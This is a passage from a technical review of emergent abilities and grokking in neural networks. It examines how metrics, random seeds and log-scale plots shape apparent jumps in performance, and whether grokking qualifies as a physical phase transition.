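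Training only one model of each size can hide a steady rise in the chance of learning a task. Suppose that chance is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. With one model of each size, the results have a 54% chance of showing a clean jump, with failure up to some size and success from then on. They have a 39% chance of showing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups were an artifact of exact match by using a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the groups remained. They found similar groups in the half-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 after resetting its last attention layer and output layer and training it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, some of the 80 runs scored near zero, while others scored 25%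 or more. The runs also formed separate clusters in their loss on MMLU answers, but not in their loss on the training text. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached at least chance level on the same mixture.

This is direct evidence against the idea that continuous metrics always smooth out a jump. However, the experiment with Qwen2.5 only imitates separate training runs, because most of each model was already trained. And the low-scoring models were the ones that hadn't relearned the answer format, so the split doesn't show a sudden gain in knowledge.

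Baherwani and colleagues found a mechanism that could produce such splits. Besides the repetition task described earlier, they tested whether Pythia models could complete repeated words, continue numbered lists and identify which of two people in a sentence received something. The probability of the correct token typically stayed very low, then rose abruptly between one saved version of the model and the next, as several attention heads began attending to the relevant words.

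The answers were single tokens, so exact match over many tokens can't have caused these jumps. Probability can still hide early progress, because a hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1% would look flat on a scale from 0 to 100%. Baherwani and colleagues also tested one prompt at a time. Models learned to answer different prompts of the same kind at different times, so a benchmark that averages over many prompts would show a more gradual rise.

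Their experiments on artificial tasks suggest why learning where to attend can take so long. In one, a transformer had to apply a simple rule to neighboring cells in a row, and longer rows made the initial plateau longer. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. As in their sparse parity task, biasing attention toward the right cells nearly removed the plateau, cutting it to about 100 steps regardless of row length. Models with more attention heads generally learned better, perhaps because each head searches for a useful pattern separately. That would explain why larger models succeed more often, since they would have more chances to find the right pattern before training ends.

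Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that individual tokens are learned at similar times in runs with different seeds. The studies may not conflict. Wang and colleagues compared only three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and most tokens in ordinary text don't require a rare skill. The random outcomes occurred mainly in models that could barely learn the task.

### Whether smoother metrics make abilities predictable

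A smooth metric is useful for forecasting only if researchers can extrapolate it and then convert the result into the score they care about. Wei wrote that there was no substantial evidence that this worked for exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. In the original work on emergent abilities, the loss on a task often improved while accuracy was still at chance, but Wei and colleagues couldn't use this to predict when accuracy would rise.

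Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, later identified one reason that downstream performance is hard to predict. They examined how accuracy is calculated for five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability of the correct option among all possible tokens, divides it by the total probability of the available options, and then checks whether the correct option is the most probable of them.

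Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4% and that of a wrong option from 1% to 5%. The loss on the correct answer falls. But if these are the only two options, the correct one's share of their combined probability drops from 67% to 44%, and the model's answer changes from right to wrong. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to include the probabilities of the wrong options.

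On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was divided by the total probability of all the options, the share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score didn't help, because it also depends on the wrong options. This weakens the earlier "mirage" paper's suggestion that a continuous metric makes progress predictable as well as smooth.

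Jumps are only one way forecasts can fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sorted 46 tasks by how performance changed with scale, and only 18 improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance jumped, got worse, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend.

Pretraining loss may be a better basis for forecasts, since Du and colleagues found the same threshold at every model size they could test. Researchers who know the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate how large a model has to be to reach it, but to find the threshold they need at least one model that has already crossed it. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four difficult datasets, so those models alone would not have revealed the threshold. The loss values also depend on the training text and on how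 a model divides text into tokens, so a threshold from one model family doesn't carry over directly to another.

Looking inside a model can provide a different kind of warning. Howe found that the attention heads that precede induction also form before the ability in public models. In OLMo-2, they were present after 1 billion training tokens, before the model could continue repeated sequences.

The metric argument is therefore strongest against the claim that abilities appear sharply, mainly on tasks with long answers and no partial credit. It also shows that the smaller GPT-3 models were better at arithmetic than their scores suggested. It doesn't explain abrupt changes in the probability of a single token, or why runs with different random seeds fall into separate groups even under a continuous loss. It also doesn't remove most of the unpredictability, because a smooth curve for one quantity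 doesn't determine the score on a task. Large language models don't show delay in the sense used for grokking, because they don't reach a near-perfect fit to their training data.

### How plots against scale relate to plots against training time

A jump between two points on a scaling curve doesn't show that anything changed abruptly during training, because the points come from different networks, usually with large gaps between their sizes. A training curve follows one network, which researchers can save as often as they like. Using the same seed for all the networks on a scaling curve doesn't make them comparable, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

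The two kinds of jump could still have a common origin. Suppose a model with 50 million parameters needs 200,000 steps to acquire an ability, and one with 100 million needs 100,000. If both stop at step 143,000, as the Pythia models do, only the larger one has the ability, which then seems to require more than 50 million parameters when plotted against size. After 250,000 steps, both models would have it, and the threshold would be at a smaller size. If the time needed also varies with the seed, the share of successful models will rise gradually with size, as Zhao and colleagues observed.

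Several findings fit this account. The larger Pythia models, for example, learned earlier on average. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a task once they had reached the same pretraining loss, whether through greater size or longer training. When they plotted performance against training compute instead, the curves for different sizes usually didn't coincide. They also note that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on more and better-filtered text, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

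However, longer training can't remove every threshold. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to count from one number to another and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly at familiar lengths, but even the widest never managed the longer sequences. In the biography experiment by Gu and colleagues, where learning facts competed with learning ordinary text, small models also failed to recall the facts even after very long training. So some abilities seem to need a minimum model size or depth, while others need only enough training.

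Researchers could test whether a threshold in model size comes from stopping training too early or from a lack of capacity by training many seeds at each size, saving the models often and extending the runs. The threshold should keep moving toward smaller models as training continues if the runs were too short, but should stop moving if the smaller models lack capacity.

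## Does the metric argument also dissolve grokking?

Researchers usually plot grokking as accuracy, so the argument that harsh metrics create emergent abilities might also apply to it. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make this connection in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They argue that grokking often looks striking because of the metric and is less remarkable when plotted as ordinary loss.

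However, two parts of the argument don't apply to grokking in modular addition. The answer is a single token, so no product of per-token accuracies, p^k, sharpens the curve. The test sets are also large enough to detect very low accuracy. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 addition problems modulo 113. This left about 8,900 for testing, so one correct answer changes accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

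Two possible distortions remain. The first is that accuracy has a threshold, since the correct answer counts only if it outscores all 112 others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that accuracy can therefore stay at zero while the probability of the correct answer rises a great deal. The second is the logarithmic time axis, which squeezes late training steps together.

### One run plotted three ways

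Davies and colleagues plotted one run on division modulo 97 in three ways. It looks like grokking in accuracy, a small double descent in the logarithm of accuracy, and a large double descent in loss. The table shows why, using accuracies that roughly match their run and probabilities that are invented.

| Stage | Test accuracy | Logarithm of accuracy | Probability of the correct answer on a typical test problem | Test loss |
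|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | −4.6 | 1% | 4.6 |
| Knows that zero divided by anything is zero | 2% | −3.9 | 1% | 4.5 |
| Has memorized the training set | 1% | −4.6 | One in a million | 13.8 |
| Has learned the rule | 100% | 0 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

On the accuracy plot, the change from 2% to 1% is too small to see next to the climb to 100%. Taking the logarithm gives every halving the same height, so this change becomes a small bump. Loss rises much more as the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers, because loss has no upper limit. Accuracy hardly changes because it is already near zero and can't fall below it.

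In this run, a continuous metric replaces a flat stretch with a long deterioration. The run therefore looks no less remarkable, contrary to what Jeffares and van der Schaar would lead one to expect.

### When a cutoff creates the delay

The case that grokking is an artifact of the metric is much stronger in regression, where a model outputs a number. No natural cutoff separates right numbers from wrong ones, so researchers who want an accuracy curve have to choose one.

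Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, calculated the effect of this choice for a linear student that learns from a linear teacher. Each input consists of d random numbers, and the student sees N examples. The test loss depends equally on the student's remaining error in every direction of the input space. The training loss gives each direction a weight ν, which is how much the training inputs happen to vary in that direction. Gradient descent also removes the error faster in directions with a larger ν. If η is the step size and t is the time, the losses are approximately

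training loss = average of ν e^(−4ηνt),

test loss = average of e^(−4ηνt),

where both averages run over all directions. When ν is small, the student learns a direction slowly. The remaining error there hardly affects the training loss but counts fully in the test loss.

Let λ = d/N. If λ is below 1, the smallest ν is about (1 − √λ)². Late in training only the slowest directions matter, so both losses shrink at the rate 4η(1 − √λ)², and

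test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)².

For λ = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss. Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff ε, which turns a loss L into an accuracy of

erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows from zero. Accuracy reaches 95% when L has fallen to ε/4. The test loss gets there later because it is higher and falls at the same rate. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio between the losses by that rate gives

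delay = ln[1 / (1 − √λ)] / [2η(1 − √λ)²].

With a step size of 0.01 and a very small cutoff, the delay is about 40 steps for λ = 0.1, 700 for λ = 0.5 and 56,000 for λ = 0.9. But the student improves on new inputs all along, and nothing special happens when its accuracy rises. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy".

Kumar and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They plotted the accuracy curves for one run of a teacher-student task from *Omnigrok* using several cutoffs. Some cutoffs produced a striking delay and others didn't, while the training and test losses stayed close together throughout.

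For instance, suppose the training loss falls quickly to 0.10 and the test loss to 0.12, and then both fall by only 0.01 every 10,000 steps. If every example had the average loss for its set, a cutoff of 0.5 would show no delay, while a cutoff of 0.11 would show a delay of 10,000 steps.

In modular arithmetic, a prediction counts as correct only if the right answer gets the highest score. This threshold can still affect the shape of the curve, but researchers can't tune it to produce a delay.

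### Delays in the loss itself

Kumar and colleagues also plotted both accuracy and loss for a two-layer network trained on modular addition with squared error and no weight decay. The network answered every training problem correctly within 2,000 epochs, when its training loss was about 0.06. Its test loss fell below 0.06 only at around epoch 3,000 to 4,000, which is also when test accuracy rose. The two accuracy curves thus reflect the same threshold in the loss, but the loss curves themselves are already far apart.

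Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyze a model in which the loss and the threshold both contribute to the delay. Each input contains one weak feature that determines the label, +1 or −1, and many noise features that have nothing to do with it. Let θ be the strength with which the model uses the real feature, where 1 is ideal, and let W be the overall size of its weights on the noise features. Then

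test accuracy = Φ(θ / W) and squared test loss = (1 − θ)² + W²,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

In one of their settings, with 400 examples and 360 noise features, the model can fit more than 99% of the training labels with the noise features alone. If its weights start near zero, their equations imply that the test loss first rises from 1 to about 10, while test accuracy stays near 50%. Then θ grows slowly and the noise weights shrink. By the time θ reaches 0.5, the test loss has fallen by three quarters from its peak, but accuracy is only about 63%. Accuracy reaches 95% when θ is about 0.83. The threshold in the accuracy metric makes the improvement look later than it is, but most of the harm from fitting noise is visible in the loss. This happens even without weight decay.

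Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that a delay can occur in squared test loss with no accuracy threshold at all. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, in models with more weights than training examples. The simplest case is a task in which the right output is always zero. The training examples then put no pressure on some directions of the weights. In those directions only weight decay removes the random starting values, and the part of the test loss they cause shrinks as

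(1 − ηκ)^(2t),

where κ is the strength of weight decay. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, this part takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. With a tenth of the weight decay it takes ten times as long, while the model still fits its training data early. The proof covers any rule that the linear model can represent. The delay between a tiny training loss and a test loss below some much higher level can be made as long as desired, so it doesn't depend on a carefully chosen cutoff.

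Levi's group has also found a case that is harder to attribute to the metric than its first one. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, by Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai, shows that when a flat boundary can almost separate the training data, logistic regression can overfit for an arbitrarily long time before it generalizes. The test loss doesn't fall steadily, so the late improvement isn't just the result of applying a threshold to a smooth decline.

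The metric argument therefore explains away the delay only when training and test loss fall together and a chosen cutoff makes them appear to improve at different times. In modular arithmetic the delay is real, although its length depends on the score researchers use to mark its end.

### How sharp the jump is

The accuracy threshold can make a steady improvement look abrupt. An answer counts as correct when its margin, the score of the correct answer minus that of its closest rival, is above zero. If the average margin rises steadily from −10 to 10 over 10,000 steps, and the margins of individual problems follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% in about 1,300 steps. With a standard deviation of 5, the climb takes about 6,400 steps. The threshold therefore makes the curve steepest when the test problems are about equally hard,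 which is plausible for modular addition because one rule solves them all.

A logarithmic time axis also makes the transition look sharper. In the linear model of Levi and colleagues, the loss has to fall about 250-fold for accuracy to rise from 10% to 95%. For λ = 0.9 and a very small cutoff, this takes almost as long as the delay, but a logarithmic axis makes the climb look much shorter. In the simplest case studied by Xu and colleagues, the slow part of the test loss falls fastest at the beginning of training. The delay is real, but a logarithmic axis, which they describe as the common choice for grokking, makes this steady decay look like a plateau followed by a sharp drop.

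Miller and colleagues avoid this distortion by fitting S-shaped curves to training and test accuracy in ordinary time. They measured the slope of the test curve at its midpoint and also divided it by the slope of the training curve, which gives a ratio that doesn't change if the whole run takes twice as long. Both the slope and the ratio fell as the relative delay grew. In the linear model, this is partly because the loss falls more slowly when λ is close to 1, which lengthens both the delay and the climb.

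This method still uses accuracy, so separating the effect of the threshold from a real acceleration in learning would require fitting the loss curves as well. For modular addition, the loss is clearly still somewhat sharp. In the main run that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the test loss was flat for about 8,000 epochs after memorization and then dropped within about 4,600 epochs.

### Gradual change behind the jump

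To find out what happens during the flat stretch, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and combines the angles of a and b to get the angle of a + b. The score for each possible answer c is approximately a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

which are all at their maximum when c is the correct answer. The network uses five values of k, called its key frequencies. One would be a poor guide, because the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 where the right one scores 1. With five frequencies, a wrong answer that does well on one usually does badly on others.

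They used this explanation to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only a constant and the parts of its scores that depend on a + b at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network could do with the general rule alone. Excluded loss is the training loss after they remove only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network could do by memorization.

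| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually relies more on the rule and less on memorization, even for the training problems. Its test answers are still bad because the memorized solution interferes with the rule. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes most of the memorized solution and the test loss drops. The jump therefore comes after the network has built a working version of the rule.

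Tests on the finished network support this explanation. Removing any one of the key frequencies increased the loss substantially, while removing all the other components reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual, but their measurements only partly support this. The restricted loss bends when the test loss begins to drop. In the cleanup phase, the weights shrink faster and become much more concentrated on a few frequencies. The rule forms gradually, but the network removes the memorized solution fairly abruptly, and this change is visible in the weights without any accuracy threshold.

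The network can also keep changing long after the jump. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examined the practice of treating measurements of a network's structure at the moment of grokking as properties of the final solution. The main measure was effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a network's embeddings vary. Truong trained simple networks on arithmetic modulo 59 and held their weight norm at various levels. In networks that generalized fully, the effective rank when test accuracy reached 90% was typically 3 to 5 times its final value. The rank took at least another 10,000 steps to settle, about as long as the network had taken to grok.

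Measuring networks only when they grok can also hide differences between them. At one weight norm, the effective rank was 46 at grokking and ended at 42. At a slightly higher norm, it was 48 at grokking but ended at 12. How much compression remains after grokking depends on the architecture. A transformer without layer normalization had completed 87% of its compression by the time it grokked, compared with 25% after Truong added layer normalization, though this comparison used few seeds. These results show that a network's structure can keep changing after its accuracy jumps, although a falling rank isn't the same as better performance.

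### Hindsight and forecasts

Researchers who know the final network can nearly always find some quantity that approached its final value gradually, such as the distance between the current weights and the final ones. Restricted loss shares the weakness of depending on the final network, which is where its key frequencies come from. A different run may use different frequencies, so nobody could have calculated restricted loss at epoch 5,000 without training to the end.

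The excluded loss provides a partial answer. During circuit formation, removing the key frequencies already made the network's answers to training problems worse, so the network was using those frequencies then, even though the researchers identified them later. Distance from the final weights doesn't show what the network is doing. The excluded loss therefore supports the claim that the rule forms before the jump, but not the stronger claim that all of the change is smooth.

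A change that precedes grokking may also be unrelated to it. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examined 179 runs that grokked, across nine tasks, using a measure of when parts of the network become synchronized. In every task, memorization preceded grokking by more time on average than synchronization did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training set will precede grokking, so an early change alone is weak evidence of a connection. Synchronization time was also of little use for predicting when a network would grok, because in eight of the nine tasks the gap between synchronization and grokking varied more between seeds than the time of grokking did.

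Replacing accuracy with loss doesn't solve the prediction problem either. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never generalize. The paper reports a warning sign in the curvature of the loss around the training path, which appeared 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. A power law closely related the amount of warning to the time of grokking (R² = 0.97), but the runs covered a 300-fold range of step sizes. Smaller steps slow training as a whole, so some of the close fit may reflect that rather than an ability to predict individual runs.

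*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts the time remaining until grokking from spectral entropy, which is high when variation is spread evenly over many directions. Its formula explained about half of the variance in that time. The average warning was about 12,000 steps, counted from the first step at which the prediction was within 20% of the truth, but someone watching the run wouldn't know when that step had arrived. The formula was also fitted only to runs that grokked, so the result doesn't show whether the method can recognize a run that never will.

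Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen. Howe tested forecasts more strictly, fixing the rules before the new runs began and using runs that never generalized as controls. For the MNIST version of grokking, a forecast based on several internal measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, on seeds it hadn't been fitted to. But when Howe controlled the weight norm during training, the same forecast gave almost no useful warning.

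Grokking was harder to predict in modular arithmetic, where some networks built the relevant structure but never generalized. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking. No forecasting rule could keep the false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Grokking can thus be predictable under a familiar training recipe, but gradual progress inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will generalize.

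## Are these phase transitions in the physicist's sense?

Many papers on grokking and emergent abilities call the sudden improvement a phase transition. Some use the term only for a sharp bend in a curve, as Olsson and colleagues do when they call the formation of induction heads a "phase change". The term has a more specific meaning in physics, and a steep curve from one network isn't enough to establish a phase transition in that sense.

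### What physics requires

A phase transition in physics involves four things:

- an order parameter, which is a measurable quantity that is small in one phase and large in the other, such as the density of water or the magnetization of iron
- a control parameter that the experimenter can set, such as temperature
- a system size that can grow without changing the kind of system, such as the number of molecules
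- a singularity in the limit of infinite size, meaning that the order parameter jumps or has a kink at one exact value of the control parameter

System size matters because the laws that govern the parts are smooth. For example, suppose a system of N parts can be in state A or state B, and x measures how strongly each part favors B. The probability of finding the system in state B is then

1 / (1 + e^(−Nx)).

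With 10 parts, this probability climbs from 10% to 90% as x goes from −0.22 to 0.22. With 1,000 parts, it makes the same climb between −0.0022 and 0.0022. Only an infinitely large system would switch at exactly x = 0. Every real system is finite, so physicists check whether the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows.

Boiling is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. For water, that parameter is density, which drops about 1,600-fold at 100 °C and normal pressure. Liquid and steam can coexist at that temperature, and very clean water can get hotter than 100 °C before it suddenly boils. The state of the water then depends on its history as well as its temperature, which physicists call hysteresis.

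When an iron magnet is heated, its magnetization shrinks to zero at about 770 °C without a jump, so the transition is called continuous. Near this critical temperature T_c, the magnetization follows a power law, (T_c − T)^β, where β is called a critical exponent. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which describes grokking in these terms, explains that such exponents depend only on the number of dimensions, the symmetry and the range of the interactions. Quite different materials can therefore share them.

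Butter softens quickly as it warms, but over a range of temperatures. A bigger block softens over the same range, so there is no singularity in the limit of infinite size. Physicists call this kind of change a smooth crossover.

### Changes in time and changes in a control parameter

In physics, a phase transition occurs at a particular value of a control parameter such as temperature. Water boils at 100 °C, however long it takes to heat. A jump in accuracy at step 100,000 of one training run, however, is a change over time with all the settings fixed. To find a transition in a control parameter, researchers have to train many networks with different settings, such as different fractions of the addition table, and compare their final states.

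A sharp boundary and a delay in generalization can each occur without the other. Networks on the favorable side of a boundary may generalize immediately. In the ridge regression studied by Xu, Vardi and Safran, the delay comes from weight decay slowly removing what is left of the starting weights, which doesn't require a boundary.

Many papers go from describing a change during training to claiming a phase transition without new evidence. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) notes that two recent accounts of grokking as a geometric or basin-selection transition measure only one network over one training run. Such measurements can describe a change over time, but they don't involve varying a control parameter or increasing the system's size.

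### Two theories with exact transitions

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a transition that occurs as a control parameter varies. They considered networks trained with weight decay and random noise for so long that the distribution of the weights stops changing. After that point, the network's behavior depends on the number of examples, the strength of the noise and the width of the network rather than on training time.

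In one of their tasks, the correct output depends on a single direction in the input, through a linear term and a smaller cubic term. The order parameter, Φ, is the overlap between a neuron's input weights and that direction. If the input has d dimensions, the probability of a given overlap is proportional to

e^(−d S(Φ)),

where S is a curve whose lowest points are the likeliest values of Φ. The dimension d plays the part of N in the two-state example. At first the lowest point is at Φ = 0, where neurons ignore the relevant direction. More data or less noise lowers the curve near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1. When these points become as low as the one at zero, some neurons begin to align with the relevant direction.

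The neurons don't all align at once. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing steam in a closed container. Droplets form when the pressure gets high enough, but each droplet relieves some of the pressure, so only part of the steam condenses. In the network, the remaining error acts as the pressure. Neurons that align reduce the error, which lowers the pressure on the others to align. The result is a mixed phase, with aligned and unaligned neurons in one network, until further compression (more data or less noise) aligns the rest.

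Rubin and colleagues checked this by training ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes. They started with 700 hidden units, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples, and scaled these up together. As the networks grew, a sharp bend developed in how much of the cubic term they learned, at a noise variance of about 0.18. Physicists look for this kind of sharpening with size as evidence of a phase transition.

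However, the transition they found is in feature learning and covers only part of grokking. Their calculation replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which, as they acknowledge, removes the gap between training and test performance. For modular addition they used every pair of numbers, which left none for testing. With a modulus of 401, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error shrinks by 30% in between. The theory explains why useful features might appear abruptly as data increases, but not why a network memorizes first or how long it then takes to generalize.

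Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved models in which the transition is in time. In the simplest one, each input is a single number. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε. The model has one adjustable number, a threshold b, and classifies everything above b as positive. Training moves b toward the average of the training inputs. If b starts too high, the model misclassifies the positive inputs between ε and b, and its test error is

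½ (1 − e^(ε − b)) while b > ε, and 0 after that.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1, the training inputs average zero, and b starts at 1, so that b = e^(−t). If the lowest positive training example is at 0.5, the training error reaches zero at t = 0.7, when the test error is still about 16%. The test error reaches zero at t = 2.3. Just before then, the test error is proportional to the time remaining, a power law with an exponent of 1. In a version with D-dimensional inputs spread evenly over two balls, the exponent is (D + 1)/2. Žunkovič and Ilievski therefore call grokking a second-order phase transition, an older name for a continuous one, with time in place of temperature.

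The singularity in this model is mathematically exact, but it arises because the data have a gap with sharp edges, which makes the test error reach exactly zero at a definite moment. In physics, the singularity at a phase transition comes from a very large number of parts acting together, whereas this model has one adjustable number. Žunkovič and Ilievski connect their models to large systems by showing that learning a local rule on infinitely long inputs can reduce to a problem of this kind. The exponents also don't imply a visible jump. With five-dimensional inputs, the exponent is 3, so the error levels off very gradually as it approaches zero.

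The same model also shows how different the two kinds of claim can be. Whether the test error ever reaches zero depends on which training examples the model happens to get. With two examples per class and no penalty on the weights, the probability of success is

1 − (1 + 2ε) e^(−4ε).

A successful run has an exact transition in time, but the chance of success changes smoothly with the control parameter ε, from about 20% at ε = 0.1 to 64% at ε = 0.4, with no threshold.

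### A test on networks that learn larger and larger tables

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the physicists' procedure to a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Their control parameter is the fraction f of the addition table used for training, and their system size is the modulus p, also called the group order. They chose p over the network's width or depth because increasing it makes the task larger without changing its kind, the network or the training settings.

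Their order parameter describes the network's hidden states on held-out problems:

m = ln (variance in the five most variable directions / variance in all other directions).

If the five directions hold half of the variance, m is 0, and if they hold 90%, m is 2.2. A high value means the network has condensed its representation of the problems into a few patterns, as it does when it places numbers on circles. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 measurements of each run, so the reported value describes the end of training.

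They first trained 6,500 networks, using 50 seeds for each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions. In these networks, m rises from low to high as the training fraction increases. The rise is gradual for small primes and steeper for larger ones, and it stays near the same fraction. A smooth crossover can also steepen for a while as the primes grow, so they then ran stricter tests.

The next test uses the Binder cumulant, which summarizes how the 50 seeds differ at one setting:

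U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

The angle brackets stand for averages over seeds. U is 2/3 if every seed has the same m, and lower when m varies more between seeds. At a true transition the pattern of variation is the same at every size, so curves of U for different sizes should all cross at one value of the control parameter. After Bi and colleagues set aside outlying crossings, the rest clustered around f = 0.39, with no significant drift as p increased.

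They then looked at how much m varied between seeds. As the system grows, the peak of this variation should level off in a smooth crossover but keep growing as a power of the size at a phase transition. They fitted both curves and compared them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a formula fits and penalizes extra parameters. The power law scored better by 11.4 points. Both formulas have two parameters, so the difference reflects only the fit. If each prime supplies one data point, the total squared error of the leveling-off curve was about 2.4 times that of the power law.

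A second, finer set of runs covered the region near the crossing:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing point | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage over a smooth crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite size | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

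The case against a smooth crossover got stronger, although four of the six primes had already been in the first set. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple kind of crossover. Their curve, proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), cannot grow faster than linearly with p. It would fit badly if the variation grew faster than that over the tested range, even if the variation leveled off at larger p.

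The last row of the table concerns the order of the transition. At a first-order transition, U should develop a deep negative minimum as the system grows, and the seeds should split into two groups, one in each phase. The first set of runs suggested a continuous transition. In the second set, U became negative for the two largest primes, but the seeds still formed a single group. Without a split, a negative U is only weak evidence of a first-order transition, because a few outliers can cause it. If 49 seeds had m = 1 and one had m = 5, U would be about −1. Bi and colleagues leave the order unresolved.

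The missing split isn't strong evidence against Rubin and colleagues' account either. In their mixed phase, the two kinds of neuron coexist inside each network, so different seeds could all look alike. Measuring how the neurons are distributed within one network would test their account more directly.

The main result has other limits. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and estimates of one exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes Bi and colleagues compared. The network's hidden states always had 128 dimensions, so it might lack the capacity for a much larger p. All 50 seeds at a given setting shared one split of the table into training and test problems, so an unusual split could shift that setting's result.

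The critical fraction clearly depends on the network. Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalized immediately from 20% of the table for addition modulo 401, about half the fraction that Bi and colleagues found for similar primes. This dependence alone doesn't count against a phase transition, since different liquids also boil at different temperatures. But Nanda and colleagues' networks needed about 60% of the table to generalize without delay for modulus 113, so this fraction seems to fall as the table grows. If the fraction needed to generalize at all also keeps falling, there is no fixed critical fraction in the limit of infinite size.

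Most importantly for grokking, m describes only a network's final state, so it contains no information about the delay. A network that learns the rule at once and one that memorizes for 20,000 steps first can end with the same m. Bi and colleagues therefore have good evidence for a sharp boundary between memorizing and generalizing networks under one training recipe, but the delay needs a separate explanation.

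### Avalanches in the gradient

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looked for a transition in the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes. Wang treats each weight as a point in a random graph, with a starting value equal to the size of its gradient. Any point whose value is in the top 10% passes 30% of it to its neighbors, which may push them over the cutoff too. This chain of passes is called an avalanche, and its size is the total number of passes. The largest avalanche grows roughly as N^D, where N is the number of weights.

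Wang calls D the dimension. Independent random gradients give a D of about 1. Across networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, D was 0.90 before the networks learned their task and 1.20 afterward. Before learning, the largest avalanche was therefore about 18 times as large in the biggest network as in the smallest, and after learning it was about 47 times as large.

The task was XOR, in which the network must determine whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The networks trained on all four possible inputs, which left no held-out examples. Test performance therefore couldn't lag behind training performance, so this isn't grokking. Wang acknowledges that it isn't the usual delayed generalization but considers this an advantage because the setup isolates the change in the gradients. Wang also says that a companion study found the "identical" signature in a standard grokking task.

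That companion study, Wang's *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), reports the opposite change in transformers that grokked addition modulo 59, where D fell from 1.12 to 0.92. Wang interprets the two results as evidence that D = 1 attracts both systems. But D doesn't stay at 1 in either system, and any quantity that starts on one side of 1 and ends on the other has to cross it.

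D stayed above 1 in runs that never grokked, which suggests that it tracks something related to generalization. The result still doesn't meet the standard for a phase transition. Wang combines networks of all sizes to calculate a single D at each moment, so the result can't show whether the change gets sharper in larger networks. The horizontal axis is also training time, measured relative to when each run grokked. The networks that grokked show no clear crossing when D is plotted against ordinary time.

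### Glass and barriers

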